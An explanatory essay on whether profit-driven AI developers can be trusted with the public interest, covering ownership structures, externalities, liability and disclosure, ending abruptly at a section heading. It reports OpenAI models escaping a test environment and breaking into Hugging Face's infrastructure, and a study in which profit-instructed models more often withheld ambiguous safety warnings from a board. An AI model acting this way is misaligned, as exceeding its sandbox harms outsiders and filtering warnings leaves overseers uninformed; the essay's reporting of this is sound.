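# Can the Profit Motive Be Trusted with AI When the Public Interest Is at Stake?

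## The question, the companies and the basic ideas

Private companies build most of the strongest artificial intelligence (AI) systems, largely with money from investors who expect a return. The systems also affect people who invested nothing, including many who have never used a chatbot. Economists, lawyers and the companies disagree about whether society can rely on the profit motive, the aim of earning more than one spends, when investors' interests differ from everyone else's. They also disagree about what should restrain or replace the profit motive if society can't rely on it.

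Those interests can conflict when a company decides whether to release a model. Suppose a developer with a finished model can sell access this month, ahead of its rivals, or spend another three months testing whether the model would help a criminal break into hospital computers. The company's owners would bear much of the cost of waiting, while most of the benefit would go to hospitals and patients who may have no dealings with the company. Developers routinely face such choices. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, told prospective investors in October 2026 that it regularly judges whether a model is safe enough to release and cannot guarantee that its safeguards will be adequate, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. It added that other developers may not take similar measures. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* pointed out that the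 company's value depends on the continued spread of a technology that its makers say could do harm worldwide.

### Profit, shares and duties

Profit is what remains of a company's revenue after its costs. A company can pursue profit for years without making any. In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, a study of whether AI companies' legal forms affect their conduct, Lévesque (2026) cites an operating loss of $1.26 billion at Anthropic on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Investors put up with losses because they expect profits later, and that expectation puts pressure on managers well before the company makes any.

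A share is a unit of ownership in a company, and its holder is a shareholder. A share normally carries a claim on part of the company's value and a vote on its affairs, but a company can separate the two. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before it first sells shares to the American public, describes classes of shares that combine them differently. Members of the public buy Class A shares, which have one vote each. Class N shares, held mainly by business partners, have the same claim on the company's value but almost no votes. A single Class F share, owned by a company that the seven founders set up, has no claim on that value but carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters.

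Shareholders usually elect the directors, who appoint the chief executive and oversee the managers. Directors owe a duty of care (they must inform themselves before they decide) and a duty of loyalty (they may not use their position for their own gain). In an ordinary company, American law requires directors to be loyal to the company and its shareholders, but courts give them wide discretion to judge what will serve shareholders in the long run. A board can therefore hold back a model to protect the company's reputation without breaching its duties. Shareholder primacy is the view that directors should run a company for the benefit of its shareholders, within the law.

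Two legal forms depart from that view. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a public purpose stated in its charter. A nonprofit may earn a surplus but may not pay it out to the people who control it, a rule economists call the nondistribution constraint.

### What prices leave out

An externality is a cost or benefit of a transaction that falls on people outside it and is not included in the price. Factory smoke is the usual example, and the hospital's stolen records would be another. In economics, a public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others and that nobody can easily keep others from using. A published method for detecting dangerous behaviour in AI models comes close. Companies tend to supply too little of a public good because they cannot charge everyone who benefits.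 Social surplus is the sum of all benefits to everyone minus all costs to everyone.

Some invented figures illustrate how these ideas apply to the release decision. Delaying release by three months for extra testing would cost the developer $300 million in profit and its customers $200 million in benefits beyond what they would have paid. The testing would lower the chance of a serious accident from 2% to 1%. An accident would do $100 billion of damage, of which the company would bear $5 billion, in lawsuits and lost business, and outsiders the rest. For the company, waiting costs $300 million and saves an expected $50 million (1% of $5 billion), so it releases. For everyone together, waiting costs $500 million and saves an expected $1 billion (1% of $100 billion), so social surplus is $500 million higher if the company waits.

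More generally, write r for the reduction in the chance of an accident, L for the company's own loss if one happens, H for the loss to others, π for the profit that a delay forgoes and c for the customers' forgone benefit. Then:

- waiting pays the company when r × L > π;
- waiting raises social surplus when r × (L + H) > π + c.

Profit-seeking fails the public when the second condition holds and the first does not. How often that happens depends partly on how much of the damage the company must pay for and how much the tests reduce the risk. If courts made the company pay $40 billion of the damage, waiting would save it $400 million, and it would wait voluntarily. If the tests cut the risk by only a tenth of a percentage point, the delay would prevent $100 million in expected damage at a cost of $500 million, and a rule requiring it would be a mistake. Some of the profit the company gives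 up may go to a competitor, which lowers the cost of the delay to society, but if the competitor is careless, the delay also improves safety less.

### When an AI decision concerns the public

Most of an AI company's decisions are ordinary business, such as the price of a subscription, which the company and its customers can settle between them. But some decisions expose third parties to harm. According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, Anthropic mentions in its filing AI systems that might "take harmful actions independently and at scale", and people using its models to build weapons. Making the company pay for such harm afterwards has a limit, because no company can pay out more than it has. Anthropic concedes that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic accident, CBS News noted.

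Some effects of AI cannot be undone. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, cannot withdraw them the way a drug maker can withdraw a harmful medicine. Anthropic also describes a slower way that harm could become irreversible. Models now help to build their successors, and a flaw could pass from one generation to the next without anyone noticing. Markets and regulation improve largely in response to failures, which is little help if the first failure is permanent.

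Another concern is that whoever controls a very capable system may be able to shape markets, elections or wars, which gives people outside the company a stake in who controls it. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, argued in June 2026 that AI should be spread broadly and that neither a few companies nor governments should control it, according to Business Today's *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power* (2026).

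Another issue is how the gains from AI, which may be very large, are divided. The listing of SpaceX, the rocket company that now owns the AI developer xAI, made Elon Musk the world's first trillionaire, according to the Associated Press' *Elon Musk’s SpaceX reports a profit*. Musk, Anthropic and Anthropic's founders have each offered gifts, in amounts they chose themselves. Musk later promised a SpaceX share to every child in America, without explaining how. Anthropic pledged 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund. Its founders have pledged 80% of their own equity to charity, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

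None of this settles who should decide what the public interest requires in a given case. The journal article *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* argues that orderly consultation by companies is not enough, and that people outside the companies also need room to contest their decisions.

### Who owns and who controls the developers

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models of their day, differ considerably in legal form. The table shows their legal forms as of December 2026, with Alibaba as the Chinese example.

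| Developer | Legal form | Who controls the votes | Do shares trade publicly? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Public benefit corporation under a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation | The Foundation appoints and can remove every director | No; it has filed confidentially for a listing |
| Anthropic | Delaware public benefit corporation | A trust elects most directors; the founders hold 50.1% of general votes | Yes, since November 2026 |
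| Google DeepMind | Part of Alphabet, an ordinary for-profit corporation | Google's founders hold shares with extra votes | Yes, as Alphabet |
| Meta | Ordinary for-profit corporation | Mark Zuckerberg, with more than half the votes | Yes |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX, an ordinary Texas corporation | Elon Musk, with about 84% of the votes | Yes, as SpaceX, since June 2026 |
| Alibaba Cloud | Part of Alibaba Group, a for-profit company | A partnership of senior managers nominates most directors | Yes, as Alibaba |

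In nearly every row, control of the company is not proportional to ownership. *OpenAI completes for-profit restructuring and grants Microsoft a 27% stake* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Microsoft received 27% of OpenAI in the October 2025 restructuring. The OpenAI Foundation holds slightly less, 26%, but it alone appoints the directors, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Zuckerberg controls Meta with less than 15% of its shares.

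The gap at SpaceX comes from its Class B shares, which have ten votes each, compared with one for Class A shares. Based on the share counts in SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026), Class B makes up 39% of the shares and 87% of the votes. Musk held about 94% of Class B before the listing, according to Mint's *How SpaceX's IPO cements Elon Musk's grip on the company*. The same article describes a Texas rule that bars lawsuits by shareholders who together hold less than 3% of the stock. At the October 2026 share price, 3% of SpaceX was worth about $60 billion.

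Even if all public shareholders at Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX voted together, they could not outvote the founders. Any pressure from investors to raise returns therefore comes mainly through the share price and the companies' need for new capital, and hardly at all through voting.

### What it means to trust a company

People who say they do or do not trust an AI company may mean any of three things. One is the motives of the people in charge, meaning whether they care about the public and would give up money for its sake. Anthropic's ordinary shareholders must take this on faith because the share structure gives them no real voice, according to the Los Angeles Times commentary *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). Motives matter a great deal in decisions that outsiders cannot check, but they are hard to observe, and the company loses them when the person who holds them leaves.

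Another is the incentives those people face, meaning the rewards and penalties attached to their choices. NDTV Profit explained that Anthropic's revenue rises and falls with use while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed, so slower growth than expected could strain its finances. One contract commits it to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Even a well-intentioned founder has to pay those bills. Lévesque concludes that the leading companies all end up settling conflicts in favour of financial interest, whatever their legal form.

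The last is the structure that can stop the people in charge if motives and incentives both fail. It may include courts, regulators and mission guardians, meaning directors or trustees whom investors did not choose and who may put a company's public purpose above returns. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, for instance, can halt a release, though the chief executive or a delegate ordinarily decides whether a model is safe enough. Those who hold such authority may still not use it. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, called the choice of Anthropic's five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals", so the structure still depends partly on the trustees' motives.

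A structure that shields managers from investors can also shield them from useful criticism. The Straits Times recalled that Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns over children's safety, after years of resisting shareholder activists who had tried to raise the subject at annual meetings. Those shareholders were asking for more care, but the founder held most of the votes and could ignore them. Conflicts over control are therefore not always between investors who want profit and founders who protect the mission.

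### A comparative question

Even if profit-seeking companies sometimes harm the public, it doesn't follow that something else would do better. Governments also fail. Officials may know less about a model than its developer does, and they may want to use AI for their own purposes, such as state surveillance, which Anthropic has long warned about. Companies and their owners can also influence the governments that are supposed to restrain them. The Associated Press reported that Musk, whose company holds large federal contracts, spent $276 million supporting Republican candidates between July and October 2026. Nonprofits don't face pressure to pay dividends, but they still need money, and their boards may not be accountable to anyone in particular. Many of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also sit on the board of the business it controls, where, as the tax scholar Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker,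 "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

A fair test compares how real companies, governments and nonprofits would handle the same decision, given the usual ignorance and temptations of each. It has to count both the benefits and the harms that a delay or ban would prevent. It also has to account for what happens elsewhere, since another developer may release a similar model a few months after one holds its own back.

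People who have thought about the problem give five main answers, and a good many hold more than one of them.

1. Leave it to the market, because companies that compete for customers and answer in court for the damage they do will serve society better than anyone who tries to direct them.
2. Let companies seek profit, but regulate them from outside so that they bear the costs they would otherwise leave to others.
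3. Write a public purpose into the company itself, and give somebody other than the investors the power to defend it.
4. Spread the shares so widely that the people who profit from AI and the people who live with its effects are largely the same.
5. Take the most advanced AI out of for-profit hands and give it to nonprofits, governments or an international body.

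## The case that profit-seeking companies serve society best

People who would leave AI to the market argue that a company in a competitive market, bound by ordinary law, can profit only by making something that buyers value above its cost. Even owners who care only about their own returns therefore end up working for their customers. Some, following Milton Friedman, add a separate moral argument that managers have no right to spend the owners' money on public causes.

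### What prices, profits and losses do

The case begins with the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument, in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), that no planner could ever hold the facts needed to run an economy well. Many of those facts are local and short-lived, such as which machine stands idle this week or which ship is about to sail half empty. The people on the spot know them, but statisticians lose them when they combine things that differ in ways that matter for the decision.

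Hayek used tin to show how prices coordinate people's decisions. If a source of tin fails or somebody finds a new use for the metal, tin becomes scarcer and its price rises. Manufacturers then use less tin or switch to substitutes. The switch raises the price of the substitutes, so the people who use those adjust too. Thousands of people economise on tin without anyone ordering them to, and hardly any of them know why it became scarcer.

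Profit gives people a reason to act on prices. A company that buys labour, electricity and computer chips must pay at least what other users would give for them. If it sells its product for more than it paid, buyers value the product above the other things those inputs could have made. The profit attracts investors and imitators, and output grows. A company that makes a loss uses inputs that would be worth more elsewhere. Its investors lose their own money, and when they stop funding it, its engineers and computers go to somebody else.

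This argument suits AI rather well, because a language model is a general tool and its makers can't know in advance where it will be most useful. Anthropic's recent growth owes much to its programming tool, Claude Code, according to Head Topics' *Anthropic raises $81.31 billion in record IPO, largest stock-market debut ever*. The company had 11,900 customers paying at least $100,000 a year in September 2026, up from about 1,500 at the end of 2025. An official trying to ration computing power among the possible uses of AI in 2023 would have had to guess at this demand.

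Hayek conceded that a body of well-chosen experts might have the best scientific knowledge, but he insisted that this is only a small part of the knowledge an economy needs. A small law firm should judge whether a model can help with its leases, but experts seem much better placed to judge whether it can help someone make a weapon. So Hayek's argument is strong against a ministry that decides what people may use AI for, but much weaker against one that tests models for a few specific dangers.

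### What the first welfare theorem guarantees

Economists have also proved a result, the first fundamental theorem of welfare economics, that gives the case for markets an exact form. It has four conditions:

- Markets are complete: people can trade everything they care about, including future goods and insurance against every possible event.
- There are no externalities.
- Buyers and sellers are price-takers, meaning that none of them is big enough to influence the price.
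- Everyone has good information about what they are buying and selling.

If all four hold, self-interested trade leads to a Pareto efficient outcome once prices have settled so that supply equals demand. Nobody can then become better off without somebody else becoming worse off.

The guarantee is narrower than it may sound. An economy in which one person owns nearly everything can be Pareto efficient, since any gift to the others would leave the owner with less. The theorem also takes the available technology as given, so it doesn't establish whether a market will invent the right things, or invent them quickly enough. If one of the theorem's conditions fails, the guarantee no longer holds, but the market doesn't necessarily do badly.

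### How little innovators keep

Defenders of markets cite a 2004 estimate by the Yale economist William Nordhaus that innovators in the American economy had kept only 2.2% of the value of their innovations to society. The economist Don Boudreaux restated this in his Cafe Hayek blog post *What a Bargain!* (2004) as a price of $2.20 for every $100 of benefit.

Nordhaus modeled an innovation that lowers the cost of producing something. The innovator keeps part of the saving as profit above the normal return on capital, and competitors reduce that part each year. He fitted the model to figures on productivity and profits in American business outside farming from 1948 to 2001. He concluded that innovators kept about 7% of the gain at first, and that this share shrank by about 20% a year. A simplified calculation shows how these numbers lead to 2.2%. If the saving lasts forever and we discount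 the future at 9% a year, the innovator's share of the total gain is 0.07 × 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.20), or about 0.022.

A hypothetical example shows the same thing for a single company. A developer spends $100 million building an AI bookkeeper. A million small firms would each pay up to $1,500 a year for it, and serving each firm costs $200. In the first year the developer charges $300, because firms would keep their current accountants' software rather than pay an unproven supplier more. It earns $100 million above its running costs. In the second year rivals copy the product and the price drops to $220, so the developer earns $20 million above its running costs. From the third year the price equals the running cost of $200, and the developer earns nothing more.

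| Year | Price | Developer's margin | Users' gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $300 | $100 million | $1,200 million |
| 2 | $220 | $20 million | $1,280 million |
| 3 to 5 | $200 | $0 | $3,900 million |
| Total | | $120 million | $6,380 million |

The table assigns all the margin to the original developer and ignores interest. After development costs, the company has made $20 million, while its users are $6.4 billion better off. The developer's margin is less than 2% of the total.

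If development cost $150 million instead of $100 million, the developer would lose $30 million and so would never start, and society would forgo more than $6 billion. So although Nordhaus's estimate strongly supports the profit motive, it is also evidence that profit may encourage too little innovation. Boudreaux wondered why innovators work for so little, and relayed Nordhaus's own suggestion that they are too optimistic. Fame makes up some of the shortfall, according to Marginal Revolution's *The returns from innovation* (2004).

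I would be careful about relying too heavily on the 2.2% figure, because it is an average over all productivity growth, including growth from public research or from small improvements nobody owned. A company with one big breakthrough may keep a much larger share.

The average also obscures cases in which being first rewards a company more than it benefits the public. If two companies are about to release equivalent models, the one that releases a month earlier may win billions in business, while the public only gets to use such a model a month sooner.

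### Capital, prices and users' gains in AI

Investment has followed demand. Anthropic's annualised revenue reached $81 billion at the end of October 2026, up $10 billion in a month, Head Topics reported. Its listing in November raised a record sum of about $81 billion, and seven technology companies privately bought a further $26 billion of shares, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026). After fees and the part that went to existing shareholders, Anthropic expected to receive $104.8 billion to spend on computing, staff and other costs. The private purchases are weaker evidence of public value than the other figures, because $20 billion of the $26 billion came from Google and Nvidia, which both stand to gain if Anthropic buys more of the cloud services and chips they sell.

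Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score fell about 13-fold a year across five standard tests of mathematics, science and games. In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a set of doctoral-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model did as well for $0.0004 a question. The cost falls fastest just after a capability first appears, by 66% a quarter, and the decline slows to 32% a quarter two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that a company can briefly charge a premium for something new before competition and better engineering bring the price down, which is similar to the pattern in Nordhaus's model.

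In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that prices fell more slowly, by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, and tried to separate competition from the other causes. They compared closed models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run, so sellers can't charge much above cost. Prices for closed models fell only slightly faster, so shrinking profit margins explain a small part of the drop. Better algorithms account for about a threefold fall each year and cheaper hardware for much of the rest. Competition still matters because it forces companies to pass these savings on. Investors' subsidies can't explain the trend either. A company that lost a dollar for every dollar of revenue could break even by doubling its prices, if its customers stayed, and a doubling is small compared with a 13-fold fall.

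For the best models, however, Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the same tests rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, as models grew and spent longer reasoning. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports prices from one cent to $150 for a million tokens (the fragments of words that models process). Benchmarks may also overstate how capable the cheaper models are. Developers often train small models to imitate large ones, and the imitations tend to do better on benchmarks than in other work, as Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) pointed out.

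The most direct evidence of public benefit comes from users. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked roughly 1,900 Americans in March 2026 whether they would give up all AI chatbots for a month for a randomly chosen sum between $1 and $500. From the share who accepted each offer, they calculated that the average user would want $124.50 a month. With 115 million adult users, this comes to $172 billion a year, up from $116 billion in July 2025. An update, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, puts the total at $183 billion in July 2026, although the value per user had fallen slightly since March.

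Brynjolfsson and colleagues use an estimate that consumers worldwide paid only about $14 billion for such tools in 2025. Collis calculated that American users received 93% of the 2024 gains. These comparisons leave out most of what businesses pay, though, and Anthropic's revenue alone is now several times $14 billion. They support the claim that chatbot users get far more than they pay for, but they don't measure the share of AI's total value that developers keep.

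The total also depends heavily on a minority of users. Half of all users would give up chatbots for a month for about $11, and if everyone valued them at that, the annual gain would be $16 billion. The answers are hypothetical, and some may reflect rivalry. A student may want $200 to go without a chatbot mainly because other students would keep theirs. But the total could be too low, because 12% of users refused even $500 and the calculation treats $500 as their limit. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they leave out effects on third parties, so their figure can't show whether AI's benefits exceed its harms.

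Investors seem to expect AI developers to do better than the innovators Nordhaus studied. Anthropic's offer price valued it at about $1.5 trillion. If that were 2.2% of the value it will create, the share Nordhaus's innovators kept, the total would be about $68 trillion. This estimate is rough, because part of any company's value is an ordinary return on its capital. But investors either foresee an enormous benefit to the public or expect Anthropic to keep a much larger share than past innovators did, and we can't tell which from the share price alone.

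### The cost of delay

If AI does this much good, holding it back does harm. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who became known for warning about AI that far exceeds human abilities, makes a bold version of this argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He now compares building such AI to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal", by which he means ordinary mortality. Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* (2026) cites the roughly 170,000 deaths that occur every day as evidence that the status quo is not safe.

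Bostrom's simplest model compares expected years of life. Suppose people alive today have 40 years left on average, and would have 1,400 if superintelligence arrived safely and ended ageing. If p is the chance that it kills everyone, launching it gives an expected (1 − p) × 1,400 years, and never launching it gives 40. Launching gives more expected years whenever p is below about 97%. In fuller versions, waiting can make the launch safer, and under many assumptions the best plan is then to develop the capability quickly and pause briefly before deploying it in full.

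Readers ought to be suspicious of the 97% figure, because the same calculation would justify a system certain to kill 97% of humanity, provided the survivors lived for 1,400 years. I doubt many people would accept that trade.

Its result also depends on counting only people who are already alive, whereas extinction would prevent all later generations from existing. Bostrom says in the online text of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that a full judgement would have to include other important factors.

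A more modest version of the argument applies to ordinary releases. Suppose a new model would prevent one in every thousand deaths worldwide by speeding up diagnosis and drug research. During a 90-day delay, about 15,300 people would die whom the model would have saved. If the extra testing lowered the chance of a disaster by one percentage point, the disaster would have to kill more than 1.5 million people for the delay to save lives overall. Both supporters and opponents of a delay should provide an estimate of this kind.

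Even if Bostrom is right about timing, that doesn't mean profit-seeking companies should control it. They have strong reasons to develop the capability quickly but much less reason to pause before deployment, when they have already spent the money and are about to start earning revenue.

### Which of the theorem's conditions hold for AI

Companies selling AI capabilities that are a year or so old are close to being price-takers. The best open models that run on a consumer graphics chip trail the frontier by a year or less, according to Epoch AI, a research group, so no seller can charge much for the same capabilities. This isn't true at the frontier, where training costs have grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, according to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing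 in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Companies could never recover such sums if they charged only what it costs to serve one more customer.

Defenders of the market can accept this, because they think temporary power over prices pays for innovation and is soon lost to imitators. There are signs of that loss even among the leading developers. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all cut or froze prices within six weeks in the summer of 2026. But the defence depends on the lead being temporary. If one developer's models became so good at building their successors that nobody could catch up, its customers would lose the protection of competition. Hayek himself had little liking for monopoly, which he placed halfway between competition and central planning.

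Buyers can judge some qualities of an AI model more easily than others. A programmer can see within minutes whether code written by a model runs, but can't see whether the model has a dangerous flaw that shows up once in a million uses, and the developer may not know either. Whether buyers reward safety when they can see it is a separate question. Hayek argued that people can act sensibly on a price without knowing what lies behind it, so his argument can hold even when buyers know little, but only if the price reflects the relevant facts.

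No such price exists for the gravest risks, because two other conditions fail together. The first is that prices include harm to others, with no externalities. The price of using a model covers chips and electricity but includes little or nothing for the chance that someone uses it to attack a hospital. The second is that markets are complete, which would let developers buy insurance against every kind of AI disaster. The premium would rise sharply when a test turned up something alarming, giving the developer a financial reason to wait, just as the can maker has a reason to save tin. But Anthropic itself doubts that insurers could cover a catastrophe, and some of the people at risk are not yet born and can't buy or sell anything. What a developer's staff know about a dangerous model may therefore never reach the outside world through a price.

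The economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed in 1956 that when a market fails to meet one of these conditions, moving closer to the others may make things worse. Fiercer competition normally helps buyers, but if every use of a model carries a small risk to outsiders that its price doesn't reflect, lower prices also add to that risk by encouraging more use. Regulators face the same difficulty, because a licensing rule aimed at catastrophic risk could leave the market to the two or three companies able to afford a licence and raise prices for millions of people who use chatbots for harmless things.

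## The case that profit and public benefit diverge, and that law must close the gap

Many people accept most of the case for markets and still want the state to regulate AI companies. They think competition protects customers, but developers have too little incentive to protect anyone else, and the law can provide that incentive. People on both the right and the left hold this view. The Washington Examiner's *Trusting the market on AI isn’t conservative. It’s dangerous* argues that companies pursuing profit won't reliably protect competition, privacy or basic liberties.

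Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley reached a similar conclusion from inside a company. Until November 2023, both were directors of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. They left after a failed attempt to remove Sam Altman as chief executive. They had joined hoping that a nonprofit board in charge of a profit-seeking business could be a model for others. In *AI firms mustn’t govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI’s board*, an article for The Economist, Toner and McCauley (2024) concluded that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives" and asked governments to start building effective rules at once.

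Their evidence comes from one company and a dispute they lost. Two directors who joined the board after them, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, have rejected their account. The economic case for regulation holds whoever was right about OpenAI. It applies even to a company whose managers are honest, competent and law-abiding, because some of the costs and benefits of their decisions don't appear in the company's accounts.

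### Harm to people outside the bargain

LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* recounts that in July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI ran the test for its own purposes, but another company suffered some of the harm.

In an invented example where the possible harm is much larger, a developer would earn an extra $2 billion by releasing a model early. Further testing would cut the chance of a disaster costing the public $500 billion from 1% to 0.2%. The company has only $50 billion to lose. Testing therefore lowers the expected damage by $4 billion (0.8% of $500 billion) but the company's expected loss by only $0.4 billion (0.8% of $50 billion). The company would give up $2 billion to save $0.4 billion, so it releases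 the model early. For society, waiting is better as long as the delay costs customers less than $2 billion.

In principle, the people at risk could pay the company to wait. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that if rights are clear and bargaining costs nothing, the parties to a harm will reach an efficient outcome whichever of them has to pay. Leaving customers aside, waiting costs the company a net $1.6 billion and saves everyone else $3.6 billion. Any payment between those two sums would make both sides better off, and would come to between 20 and 45 cents each if divided among eight billion people.

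But nobody can collect 20 cents from everyone on Earth, and each person does best if the others pay. Most people don't know that the company is considering a test. And a company that can earn money by holding back a risky model has a reason to build more of them. Coase himself stressed that bargaining is costly in practice, and he wanted economists to compare real arrangements, including regulation and doing nothing. His argument applies well to bargaining between a developer and a few large, informed parties. A hospital group that buys a model can insist on tests or compensation in its contract. When the risk falls on everybody, only a government can bargain for them, and it can also require the test.

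### Why a company can ignore part of the damage

Without the $50 billion limit, the developer in the example would wait, because testing would save it the full $4 billion. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it could not pay the damages a court might award. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) applies this idea to start-ups selling AI legal advice. It cites the economist Steven Shavell's argument that judgment-proof companies disregard any liability beyond their assets.

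Limited liability adds to the problem because shareholders can lose what they paid for their shares, but victims can't normally pursue the shareholders' other wealth. Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, where many large American companies incorporate, disputes the common defence that shareholders profit only after the company has paid everyone with a legitimate claim. In *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future*, Strine (2025) argues that companies pay out profits all the time, and that their shareholders often recover their whole investment and more while the victims never receive full compensation. He cites tobacco, asbestos, opioids and leaded petrol among the products that profit-seeking companies sold when the technology was new.

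*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examined which AI companies could survive a $20 billion claim, roughly the most that any company can insure against. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could. Many of the start-ups could not, and OpenAI and Anthropic would have depended on investors putting in more money. Anthropic has since raised more than $100 billion by selling shares, so a claim of that size would no longer ruin it.

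The developer in the example would wait voluntarily if it had more than $250 billion to lose, since 0.8% of $250 billion is $2 billion. Anthropic was worth six times that at its offer price, so for the largest developers the argument from limited liability is weaker than it was in 2025. It still applies, because much of a developer's value lies in its software, staff and expected profits, and after a disaster the staff could leave and the profits might never come. The government might also rescue a company the economy depended on, and a company that expects a rescue has less reason to be careful.

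Trout came to doubt that inability to pay is the main problem, contrary to an argument in Trout's earlier work. Trout suspects that Altman and Elon Musk wouldn't act much differently if each had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents, and puts more blame on the contest for market share. Companies have commercial reasons to fix frequent faults that annoy customers, such as invented facts, but a rare disaster that would mainly hurt strangers has little effect on sales. As evidence, Trout cites a survey in which 70% of machine-learning researchers wanted safety research to have a higher priority. Respondents wanted this less strongly when the question's examples of safety research included everyday problems like biased decisions. This evidence is only suggestive, since researchers' opinions don't measure what companies spend. Trout also works for an AI insurance company, which could gain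 from the compulsory insurance that the article recommends.

### Private knowledge and shared research

A developer learns about a model's dangers before anyone else because its staff run the tests, and it decides what to publish. Its silence would count against it only if outsiders knew which tests it ran and cared about the results. Companies with reassuring results would then want to publish them, and buyers could assume the worst of those that didn't. But a customer who wants help with spreadsheets has little reason to ask whether the same model could help somebody make a weapon.

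People who want compulsory disclosure think the events of 2026 support their case. After that summer's security failures, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research organisation, said voluntary reports from AI companies had "proven insufficient" and called for mandatory incident reporting. OpenAI did disclose the Hugging Face break-in to the public and European regulators. But one disclosure can't show how many other incidents a company has kept to itself, and without a duty to report, nobody outside the company can find out.

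Companies have too little incentive to fund safety research because published results are close to a public good, so competitors benefit too. Suppose a method for finding hidden flaws in models would cost $100 million to develop and be worth $40 million to each of five developers. Together they would gain $200 million, but a developer considering only its own profit would not pay $100 million to gain $40 million, however much the public would also benefit.

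Developers do fund some safety research, often because it also improves the product. For example, training models on people's ratings of their answers made the models much more useful as well as less likely to produce harmful text, and companies have refined the method ever since. Trout expects the shortage of safety research to be worst in exploratory work, such as finding designs that engineers could mathematically prove safe, because the costs come early and competitors can copy any success. Public grants are the usual remedy. Trout would add an insurer owned jointly by the developers, which could pay for research that benefits them all.

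### What AI models do when told to put profit first

Knowledge can also get lost inside a company. Businesses now use AI models to read internal documents and decide what managers need to see. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) tested whether a profit objective changes what the models pass on. Eric So, of the MIT Sloan School of Management, had eight models act as a financial assistant at a fictional maker of cleaning products. In each run the model read one of three documents, each containing an ambiguous warning sign and an in-house expert's plausible reason not to worry. In one, workplace accidents had risen from one to two to four over three quarters, but the safety coordinator noted that the total was still too low to require telling the board. The other two concerned near misses on one shift and a chemical on the border between two hazard classes.

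In some runs, the model received no objective. In others, it received instructions that its primary objective was to maximise profitability, and that it should neither escalate routine matters nor miss serious risks. A third version also explained the consequences of both mistakes. Each model responded to every combination of document and instruction 50 times, for a total of 3,600 runs. A panel of three models, including one of the eight being tested, graded the answers, and two people checked a sample of 100.

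The plain profit instruction raised the share of permissive answers, which accepted the expert's reassurance, by 6.8 percentage points. The share that recommended telling the board fell from 74.4% to 60.5%. When the instruction spelled out the costs on both sides, the share of permissive answers rose by 5.4 points and 66.0% recommended telling the board. More than 99% of the models' written reasoning acknowledged the danger. But under the plain instruction, the reasoning cited money less often as a reason to escalate (46% of runs instead of 56%) and more often as a reason to dismiss the problem (36% instead of 24%).

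Some models, including Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, did not change, while OpenAI's o4-mini became 20.7 points more permissive. In a small follow-up, o4-mini's shift shrank to about 3 points when it reasoned at greater length. A profit objective therefore doesn't have to make a model less cautious, and developers may be able to train the tendency away.

The effect also appeared only when the evidence was ambiguous. Every model escalated an obvious fire hazard, whatever its instructions. Real companies give models far more context than a single document, and these eight models are well behind the best ones available at the end of 2026.

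Profit may not be the cause. In a second study with four models, telling them to maximise efficiency or growth made them 9.7 points more permissive, compared with 8.3 points for profit. Asking them to serve all stakeholders or to show reasonable diligence had effects of more than 6 points, just short of statistical significance. A safety objective changed almost nothing. Perhaps almost any business instruction makes such models more likely to accept an expert's reassurance. Even so, the finding matters for disclosure laws, because a company can't report a danger if its software filters out the warning before anyone reads it.

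### Which kind of AI gets built

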